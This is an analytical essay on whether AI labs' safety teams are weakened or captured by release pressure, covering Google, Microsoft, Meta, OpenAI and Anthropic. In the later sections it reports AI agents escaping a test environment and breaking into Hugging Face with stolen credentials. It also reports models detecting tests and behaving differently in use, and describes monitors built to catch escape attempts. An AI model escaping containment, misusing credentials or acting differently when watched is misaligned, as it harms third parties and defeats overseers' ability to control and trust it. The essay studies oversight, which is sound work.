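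OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's leaders declared a "code red". In December Jen Gennai, the head of Google's Responsible Innovation team, suggested to her staff at a meeting that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness. Gennai said that scores on some measures, such as child safety, still had to reach 100 per cent, but that for fairness "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

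Google then asked its employees to try its chatbot, Bard. One reported that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee asked colleagues not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Members of Gennai's team assessed Bard and concluded it was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them in March, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards as an "experiment".

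*The New York Times* had published its own account earlier in April 2023, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The newspaper reported that two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch, and that Gennai edited their document to remove the recommendation against release and play down the risks. In both accounts, the reviewers objected and their director overruled them. Both rely partly on unnamed insiders, possibly the same ones. Dozens of other outlets repeated these stories, which makes the episode look better corroborated than it is.

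Gennai disputed the accounts. She told the *Times* that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms to the report. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed "the resulting analysis" to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with further training, better guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it.

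Much depends on what those senior leaders read. Heads of control functions normally correct their staff's work and escalate hard decisions. If the leaders knew that the reviewers had recommended against release, they chose to overrule them. If Gennai had removed the recommendation before the leaders saw the analysis, she had made part of the decision for them, as Credit Suisse's risk staff did over the limit for Archegos.

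If engineers strengthened the guardrails after the reviewers had finished, and tests then showed fewer dangerous answers, new evidence may have persuaded Gennai. Google has not published such results. The other precautions are weaker because limiting the number of users reduces the total harm but leaves each answer just as dangerous, and a disclaimer helps only people who heed it.

The December meeting makes capture a more likely explanation. Gennai reportedly proposed a lower standard before her team had assessed Bard, and the reason she gave was the pace of releases, which is not evidence of lower risk. Still, the figures sound like a rough guess, and it is unclear whether Google had ever set a firm limit for fairness. Without one, it is hard to prove that the team lowered its standard. Engineers in Ali's study asked ethics staff whether they needed to reach 80 or 85 per cent, and often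 got no clear answer. Metcalf and colleagues contrast technology companies with NASA, which had at least defined some losses as intolerable.

There was also a case for launching, and a person could think Google had been too cautious without having been captured. Some employees believed that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw positive changes coming from the "code red".

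Of the six outcomes, Gennai's reported conduct is closest to capture, because she headed a control function and moved its conclusion towards release without published evidence that the product had become safer. It is only a step towards capture, however, because the reporting covers one meeting and one launch. Her defence also suggests a bypass. If reviewers could not recommend against an experiment, Google had removed their power to object by calling Bard one.

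Early in 2024 *WIRED* reported that Gennai had left her post and that Google was splitting up the team and moving much of its work to the trust and safety department, which handles abuse of Google's products. In February 2025 the company rewrote its AI principles and dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Google now assesses its most capable models under a separate safety framework run by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

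### Microsoft closes one team and keeps another

Microsoft had at least two groups working on responsible AI. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules and reviewed sensitive uses, while a team called Ethics and Society helped designers and engineers apply those rules to products. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Ethics and Society had about 30 members in 2020, that Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, and that the company had just laid off the rest.

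Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which an executive announced the 2022 cuts. He said that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Most of the team would move elsewhere in the company, which he argued would bring responsible-AI work closer to the products. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, saying the pressure had not changed.

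About ten months before Google's reviewers tried to stop Bard, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking, according to Communications Today. Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The Ethics and Society team also warned that an image generator could harm artists by imitating their work. Former employees told Platformer that Microsoft had not adopted their proposed safeguards before it began testing the product publicly. Microsoft said it had changed the product in response to their concerns.

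Microsoft's team belongs in the "dissolved" category, and nothing in these accounts suggests that its members had come to share the executives' view. The company had effectively overruled the ethicists who warned about the chatbot, unless its engineers addressed their concerns before February 2023. The closure may also have affected the employees who remained. After seeing the company break up a team of ethicists while rushing to release new models, they could reasonably conclude that it was safer to help releases go ahead.

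Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, so it did not abandon oversight. A central office with the power to set rules may achieve more than a small team that can only advise. Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. But the headcount doesn't show how many of them test products and can delay them, and how many help product teams complete the paperwork. The office's record on sensitive uses would be better evidence, especially if it showed how often reviewers asked for changes and whether the business made them.

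### Meta automates its reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and dispersed its Responsible AI team in 2023. OpenAI later closed safety teams of its own. But Meta still had a large staff who reviewed new features for risks to privacy and to users, and product teams generally needed their approval before a launch. Part of this review is legally required, because a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, obliges Meta to assess the privacy risks of new or changed products before introducing them.

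In May 2025 NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported on internal Meta documents that described a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. People would no longer review projects by default, but would still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk. The documents showed that Meta was considering automating even the reviews of sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people.

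Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex ones. This argument is serious because reviewers who must read hundreds of trivial changes have less time for the important ones, and they may become as used to risk warnings as Credit Suisse's staff were to breached limits. Former employees told NPR that the change would let Meta release more products faster, with less scrutiny. One of them, who had run the earlier Responsible Innovation team, said that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that the company did not judge them mainly on privacy.

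In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Its chief privacy and compliance officer told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work and produced more consistent results. He led a control function and was defending a faster process, but he was not arguing for the release of a particular product, as Gennai reportedly was. His argument was also about accuracy, which can be tested.

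Such a test would need to count the serious risks that the questionnaire misses as well as those that reviewers miss, as some invented figures show. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 carry a serious risk. Under the old system, hurried reviewers look at all 1,000 and miss 5 of the 20. Under the new one, the questionnaire sends 100 changes to human reviewers, including 16 of the serious ones. The reviewers have more time for each change and miss only 1. With the 4 that the questionnaire missed, the total is still 5, and the company has saved a great deal of work. But if the questionnaire flags only 10 of the 20, at least 10 serious risks will reach the public.

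The product team's answers decide which changes a human reviewer sees. The team wants to launch and may not recognise a risk outside its own field. NASA's senior reviewers depended on the shuttle's engineers in the same way. If product teams regularly describe serious changes as minor, they will have bypassed Meta's remaining reviewers, however strict those reviewers are. The job cuts also dissolved part of the function. But if the automated rules are as strict as the old reviewers and sort the changes well, Meta has only changed how it carries out the check, and none of the six outcomes applies.

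Meta has not published how often its questionnaire rates a serious risk as minor. The 2019 settlement requires an outside assessor to examine Meta's privacy programme every two years, and the assessor could look into these errors. But the settlement covers privacy, so the assessor has no similar duty to check Meta's reviews of AI safety or harm to young people.

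## What do departures from AI lab safety teams show?

Between May 2024 and October 2026, many safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic, and several published letters or essays explaining why. A resignation in protest is not evidence of capture, because a captured safety engineer has come to share the company's view and has less reason to leave. Departures could still lead to a team's capture if its strictest members leave and nobody equally strict replaces them.

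These were the main departures and reorganisations:

| Date | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, which split up their Superalignment team | Complaint about resources; reorganisation |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage left OpenAI, which dissolved his AGI Readiness team | Objection to strategy; reorganisation |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team | Reorganisation |
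| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic | Objection to strategy, in general terms |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI, which put its safety teams under a joint head of research and safety | Reorganisation |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon left Anthropic | Objection to strategy |
| October 2026 | OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Dismissal |
| October 2026 | David Robinson left OpenAI | Objection to strategy |

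Few of these teams decided whether to release a model. Superalignment researched how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Mission Alignment mostly explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. Heidecke's group, Safety Systems, came closest to a control function because it tested models for dangerous capabilities. Closing a research team may make future models less safe, but it doesn't remove a check on releases.

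### Too little computing power

Leike complained mainly about resources. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but people who knew the team later told Fortune magazine that it never received this. Leike also said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time (Fortune, 2024), so the shortage probably resulted from a wider dispute. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and promised to do it.

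This complaint is easier to check than most research teams' complaints about computing power, because OpenAI had promised a specific share in writing and could publish how much the team used. If the complaint is correct, OpenAI weakened the team by withholding computing power, much as NASA weakened its safety staff by cutting their numbers, and the researchers' own views didn't change. Aaronson, then a member of the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting it up and merging it into other teams.

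### Disagreement about where the companies were going

Brundage left five months later. He said that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for AGI, but he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. He left mainly to publish more freely and independently, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. He later criticised the company's account of its own "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing AI systems in stages and correcting problems found in use.

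Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced within about a week in February 2026 that they were leaving. One was Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. In his letter, he wrote about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma did not name any rushed launch or skipped test, so outsiders can't check whether the pressures he felt affected any decision.

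Two days after Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *The New York Times* that she had resigned because the company was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She compared its direction to Facebook's and pointed out how much people had confided in the chatbot. OpenAI had already promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig objected to a revenue decision, which belongs to the first line and might never reach a safety review.

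We can learn less from the departures at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Two co-founders left that week, but their farewell messages were friendly and did not accuse the company of neglecting safety. Musk said he had reorganised xAI to work faster, which had meant parting with some people. Former employees then told The Verge that hardly anything was left of its safety work. If they were right, xAI's problem was not capture, because it had almost no safety function left to capture.

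Coxon had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he left Anthropic in September 2026, he said the two companies were gambling with people's lives, according to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (Сизов, 2026, *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*). Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for developing AI more cautiously. Amodei addressed the whole industry, and the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon prompted him.

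Altman explained the departures from OpenAI in a *New Yorker* profile by saying that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This supports the view that many of those who left had a real disagreement with him.

### Safety staff under a research leader

OpenAI described the end of the Mission Alignment team as a routine change. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in early July 2026. Heidecke's departure became public a few days later, and Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job temporarily. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. It was the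 second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The technology site Gizmodo wrote that this might simply be a young industry working out where safety checks belong, and noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting procedures to release products sooner. Heidecke had made no public accusation.

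The new structure is still risky because Jain's staff may have to convince someone who is also responsible for research progress if they want to delay a model. At NASA's Marshall center, the head of quality also reported to the director who oversaw the shuttle's hardware. But Glaese had led OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, so she knew the subject far better than the former marketing man Credit Suisse put in charge of monitoring Archegos. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may also notice a problem while a model is still in training, when it is easier to fix.

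### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. All three had often posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

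The dispute grew out of an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. Some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on promises to keep AI systems open to monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

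OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Achiam, who had left by then, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but argued that the kind of information mattered a great deal.

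Achiam is right about this. If the researchers gave METR facts it needed to understand the break-in, OpenAI punished them for helping with an inquiry that OpenAI had requested. If they passed on trade secrets unrelated to the break-in, most companies would have dismissed them. Even then, OpenAI would have removed three outspoken people from its safety staff, and their colleagues would have noticed. The three said they feared the company's handling of the matter had already made others less willing to disagree openly.

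None of this suggests that Korbak, Wang or Balesni had been captured. But dismissals can change a safety team faster than resignations because the company chooses who goes.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson's resignation became public two days later, when he published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the writing of the safety reports, known in the industry as system cards, for 12 launches of advanced models. He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules on which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

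He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, but that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He said the failures get bigger as AI systems become more capable. His main example was the Hugging Face break-in, and he attributed such mistakes to the speed and flexibility with which people at the company worked. He asked readers to imagine AI agents that never sleep acting like ransomware gangs, locking hospitals' computers until the hospitals pay (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). It might then be too late to correct a mistake afterwards.

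He found testing less reassuring for two further reasons. The industry hasn't agreed on what an aligned AI system is, so it is hard to say whether a model has passed. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested and may behave differently once in use, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

Robinson's remedy was to run AI companies like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He believed AI companies didn't know how to do this but people in other industries did. He blamed a culture that OpenAI shared with much of Silicon Valley, not bad intentions. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.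 New rules or laws would not be enough to fix that culture, he thought. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* noted, after he discussed the essay with the journalist Ezra Klein, that he did consider government regulation necessary.

He might think culture matters more than rules because a company-wide rush can make separate safety checks miss the same faults. Suppose a company runs three checks and each one misses 1 dangerous fault in 10. If they miss faults for unrelated reasons, only 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the rush makes them all miss the same faults, 1 in 10 gets through, and the second and third checks add nothing. NASA had several levels of review before each shuttle flight, but they all relied on what the same engineers told them.

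Robinson's word "guarantees" is strong but mostly fair, because a company that depends on finding faults in use needs some faults to happen. The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, because that industry also learned a great deal from crashes. OpenAI could answer that it learns from small failures how to prevent large ones, and that nobody can plan carefully for problems they have never seen. Robinson's strongest reply would be that the victim of the break-in was another company, which had not agreed to take part in a test. The agents also escaped before the release decision, so even a perfect release gate would not have stopped them.

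OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring of its models and working more with outside testers. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These steps address the break-in better than they address Robinson's complaint about culture. The promise to work more with outside testers came just after the dismissals, which were apparently over one researcher's contact with an outside tester.

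Robinson is a useful witness because he saw many launches and, according to Talking Points Memo, joined OpenAI as a sceptic about both the hopes and the catastrophic fears surrounding AI. But he was not a programmer or data scientist, and his job was to explain the technical teams' work to the public. He criticised the company's haste but did not accuse safety staff of relaxing a particular limit or arguing for a particular launch. His essay is therefore better evidence that OpenAI gave its reviewers too little time than that the reviewers had begun to push for faster launches.

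Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, thought Robinson had also absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions, for example in how he talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". But three years inside the company seem to have made Robinson more worried about AI. Someone can share much of their employer's view of a technology and still think the employer is being reckless with it.

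### How many people left?

A list of resignations can make any growing company look troubled. Gizmodo counted people who had led very different kinds of safety work, including Andrea Vallone, who studied risks to mental health and left in late 2025. Some people would have left anyway. Aaronson's two-year leave from his university was due to end soon after Leike resigned. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run OpenAI's Preparedness team, left that role in 2025 to become an intern elsewhere in the company because he wanted to build things again.

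The best-known estimate of the share who left comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. In August 2024 he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety there remained. Fortune (2024) named ten who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and another co-founder, John Schulman. If Kokotajlo's total is right and includes all ten, they made up a third of the AGI safety staff.

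Figures from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year, allow a rough comparison. While he was there, the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, and by the end he was in the top 30 per cent by length of service (Willison, 2025). Thirty per cent of 3,000 is 900, so about 900 of the 1,000 people who were there when he arrived had stayed and roughly 10 per cent had left. These are round numbers, and if he was really in the top 25 per cent, the share who had left rises to 25 per cent.

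At those rates, between 3 and 8 people in a group of 30 would leave in a year. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that 14 left in less than a year. AGI safety staff therefore probably left unusually fast in 2024, though the figures cover different periods and Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, decided who counted as working on AGI safety. The 14 decisions were also not independent, because losing a boss or a close colleague can make others leave. Futurism reported that Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, said Brundage's departure had prompted her own.

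Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. OpenAI tripled in size in a year, according to French-Owen's figures, so this could be true even if almost nobody left.

### Who remains

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members and customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient even though it competed with lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the railway's managers no longer had to listen to them.

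Safety teams could lose their strictest members in the same way. Suppose ten reviewers vote on whether to release the medicines assistant, which gives 4 dangerous answers in 1,000. The highest rates they would accept are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 in 1,000. Six vote against release and four vote for it, which blocks the launch. The three strictest reviewers then resign in protest. The next vote is four to three in favour, and the assistant is released.

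Nobody in this example has changed their mind, but the team's conclusion has moved towards release without new evidence of safety. If that lasts, the team has been captured, even though none of its members has. The result depends heavily on who is hired next. Three equally strict replacements would restore the old majority, while three people who think like the average remaining member would make it seven to three in favour of release. A written limit also helps, because the remaining reviewers would have to change it openly.

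Hirschman's theory is more complicated when people can't escape a harm by leaving. A customer who stops using a bad railway no longer suffers from it, but a researcher who thinks an AI company could cause a catastrophe is still in danger after resigning. Such researchers have good reasons to stay and push for change, or to leave and keep criticising from outside, in which case resigning can be a form of voice. This may explain why so many of those who left wrote letters and essays. Their public criticism might make a company more careful even as its safety team loses its strictest members.

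Staying also has dangers. Hirschman drew on an account of officials under President Lyndon Johnson who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the in-house doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. The officials could also tell themselves that policy would be even worse without them. A safety researcher who thinks this way might soften objections to avoid being excluded from later meetings, and staying will seem more important to them as the company becomes more reckless.

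There is little public evidence that this kind of selection has loosened standards at OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left in May 2024, warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them, as Fortune (2024) reported. Her warning concerns how well the remaining critics can work together, and doesn't show that they lowered a limit. The strongest evidence against the idea is that OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in the week Robinson left, after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported. Leike, Brundage and Heidecke had all left by then, and the safety teams had been reporting to Glaese for nearly three months.

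That decision shows that OpenAI could still stop a launch, but not that its standards were as strict as in 2024, since even a weakened team can reject a very unsafe model. The company was also under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and might have released the same model under less scrutiny.

### Why silence is hard to read

For a long time, people who left OpenAI had a financial reason to stay quiet. In May 2024 it emerged that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman then said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released former employees from the promise. The pseudonymous writer Gwern claimed in 2025 that OpenAI could still stop former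 staff from selling their shares, which would give them a reason to be careful about what they say.

A departure can look ordinary only because the person hasn't explained it. William Saunders left OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024 and at first answered "no comment" when people asked him why. By July he was publicly comparing OpenAI to the company that built the Titanic.

In June 2024, Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details of what the companies had done wrong. The agreements could explain the lack of detail, but the signatories may also have had no specific wrongdoing to report. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right only if companies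 let staff describe safety problems to somebody independent.

凤凰网 reported that after Robinson's essay appeared, some readers demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The demand is reasonable, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Criticism is more credible from someone who still owns shares, because they may lose money by making it. A person who has sold their shares has less to lose by being honest, but may also have put off objecting until after the sale.

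Shares probably have a stronger effect on the people who stay. Employees usually receive them in instalments over several years and give up the rest if they leave. A researcher who stays and says nothing in public may want the remaining instalments, fear dismissal, be arguing hard in private or think the company is careful enough. An anonymous survey like Boeing's could distinguish between some of these reasons, but it too would fail to identify people who had come to share the company's view.

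## When does a lab's own safety work speed up deployment?

When safety staff at an AI company do their job well, they often bring a launch closer, because the company can launch once they finish. The same people may design the filter that keeps a model from giving dangerous answers, test whether it works, and write the model's system card. In a bank, by contrast, the credit-risk team that sets a client's limit does not also build the product the client buys.

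Safety work that speeds up deployment is usually fine, because better evidence of safety justifies an earlier release. But safety staff can also speed up a launch with evidence that only looks stronger, or by fitting their tests to a launch date. A company can also change its rule for how much evidence is enough.

### Safeguards that make a model saleable

Training on human feedback began largely as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Amodei, published a way to teach a program a goal that is hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised whatever that program scored highly. It learned to do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for one. The researchers hoped the method would help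 keep AI systems from pursuing badly specified goals.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models to make them do what people intend, which also made them much easier to sell. A model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because the text might plausibly continue that way. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used much the same method.

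Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in a 2023 essay. He thought the method had sped up the industry only modestly, since companies had other ways to make chatbots useful, and that holding it back would have led to a more sudden jump later. He may be right, but he was judging his own research, and we can't observe how the industry would have developed without it.

An invented example shows how a good safeguard can increase total harm. Suppose the medicines assistant gives dangerous answers to 4 questions in 1,000, so the company keeps it off the market, where it harms nobody. The safety team then builds a filter that cuts the rate to 0.5 in 1,000, and the company launches the assistant. People ask it a million questions a month, and 500 of the answers are dangerous. If those people would otherwise have used web pages that are wrong 20 times in 1,000, the launch prevents 19,500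 dangerous answers a month. If they would have asked a pharmacist who almost never makes such mistakes, the launch adds nearly 500. The filter works equally well in both cases, and the team could build it without finding out which case applies.

Anthropic's position at the end of November 2026 is an unusually clear example of sales depending on safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The people who build those filters can now bring the next launch forward by months by improving them, without arguing for speed. They will come under pressure when someone has to decide whether the filters are good enough.

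Safety research can also mislead a reviewer about how much safer a model has become. In 2024 Richard Ren (not the Ren who studied Chinese red-teamers) and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in safety. They gave each of many language models a single score for general ability, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they checked how closely those scores tracked the models' results on tests that researchers describe as safety tests.

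Scores on some of the safety tests, including one of moral judgement and one of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, correlated strongly with general ability. A company could improve its results on these by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on properties that do not automatically improve as models become more capable.

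An improvement that correlates with ability can still be valuable. If a more capable assistant recommends fewer dangerous doses because it knows more pharmacology, patients are safer. The finding mainly affects who deserves credit for the improvement and where research money should go. It matters for a release decision when a team cites the rising scores as a reason to launch and gives too little weight to dangers that also grow with ability, such as skill at hacking.

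### Testing to a launch date

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers now had days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Heidecke, who then ran its safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

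Both newspapers relied partly on unnamed people. A shorter test can be as good as a longer one if computers do the work, but that depends on what the testers leave out. Suppose the medicines assistant's true rate is 4 dangerous answers in 1,000 and the limit is still 1 in 1,000. With time for 1,000 test questions, the assistant passes if it gives at most one dangerous answer, which will happen by luck about 9 per cent of the time. With time for only 250 questions, it has to give none, which will happen about 37 per cent of the time. The limit hasn't changed, but the shorter test passes a model with four times the permitted rate of dangerous answers in more than a third of cases.

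The safety team in this example could truthfully report that the model had met the standard. Whether the team has been captured depends on how it reacted to the shorter timetable. A team that warned the chief executive about the 37 per cent has been overruled rather than captured, but one that called the 250 questions sufficient, launch after launch, has in effect eased its standard. The number of questions might be the only sign of this in its records.

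By 2026, the Hugging Face break-in had shown that the launch date was not the only thing to worry about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that after the break-in OpenAI introduced monitoring tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test and alerts a human.

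Checks like these run throughout a model's development, so they are harder to cut short to meet a launch date. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses, according to 凤凰网, and it held back much of its work on its newest models until it had moved that work to the stricter safeguards. Here too the safety staff had their own product to deliver, and researchers were waiting for it.

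### Rewriting the standard

OpenAI has rewritten its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has rewritten its own equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Safety framework | Earlier version | Later version | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower in every tracked category, including persuasion | April 2025: release a model with "high" capability if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm; persuasion is no longer a tracked category; OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | A rival's release may already have raised the danger; usage rules suit persuasion better |
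| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023: pause the training of more powerful models if the safeguards they need are not ready | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone; publish regular risk reports and safety goals instead | If careful developers stop, less careful ones set the pace |

To use its clause on rivals, OpenAI has to confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI wrote these conditions in advance, which is better than changing a measure after breaking a limit, as the banks did.

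The reasoning behind the clause is also respectable. If a rival's assistant already gives 6 dangerous answers in 1,000 to millions of people, releasing one that gives 5 may do little additional harm, and may do some good if people switch to it. But suppose three companies start with limits of 1, 2 and 6 dangerous answers per 1,000. After the third releases its assistant, the first raises its limit to 5. The second then sees that both competitors have higher limits, and raises its own to 4. The first two can still point to a company with weaker safeguards, but the average limit has risen from 3 to 5. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this if the people applying it consider how other companies will respond.

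Anthropic's change is larger because the company gave up a promise instead of adding an exception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. He was the company's chief science officer and, since October 2024, also its Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person in charge of the policy was publicly arguing for relaxing it. That fits the definition of advocacy for speed fairly well, unless his argument about competitors counts as evidence about safety.

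A lab's own safety work might speed up deployment if its staff believe that advanced AI is more likely to go well if they build it than if somebody else does. Roger Dearnaley illustrates this argument with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Stopping alone would be a bad bet for people at Anthropic if they believed that advanced AI had about an 80 per cent chance of going well if they developed it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else developed it.

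The conclusion changes if stopping might persuade the others to slow down. Say that things go well 95 per cent of the time if everyone slows, and that *s* is the chance that a unilateral stop brings this about. Stopping is then the better choice when

*0.95s + 0.6(1 − s) > 0.8*

which means when *s* is above about 57 per cent. Few people would put it that high for a single company. However, if the chance of success is 65 per cent with Anthropic in front instead of 80, *s* has to be only about 14 per cent. So a great deal depends on how much safer Anthropic's staff believe their own company to be. Like the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment, they may favour their own side more than they realise.

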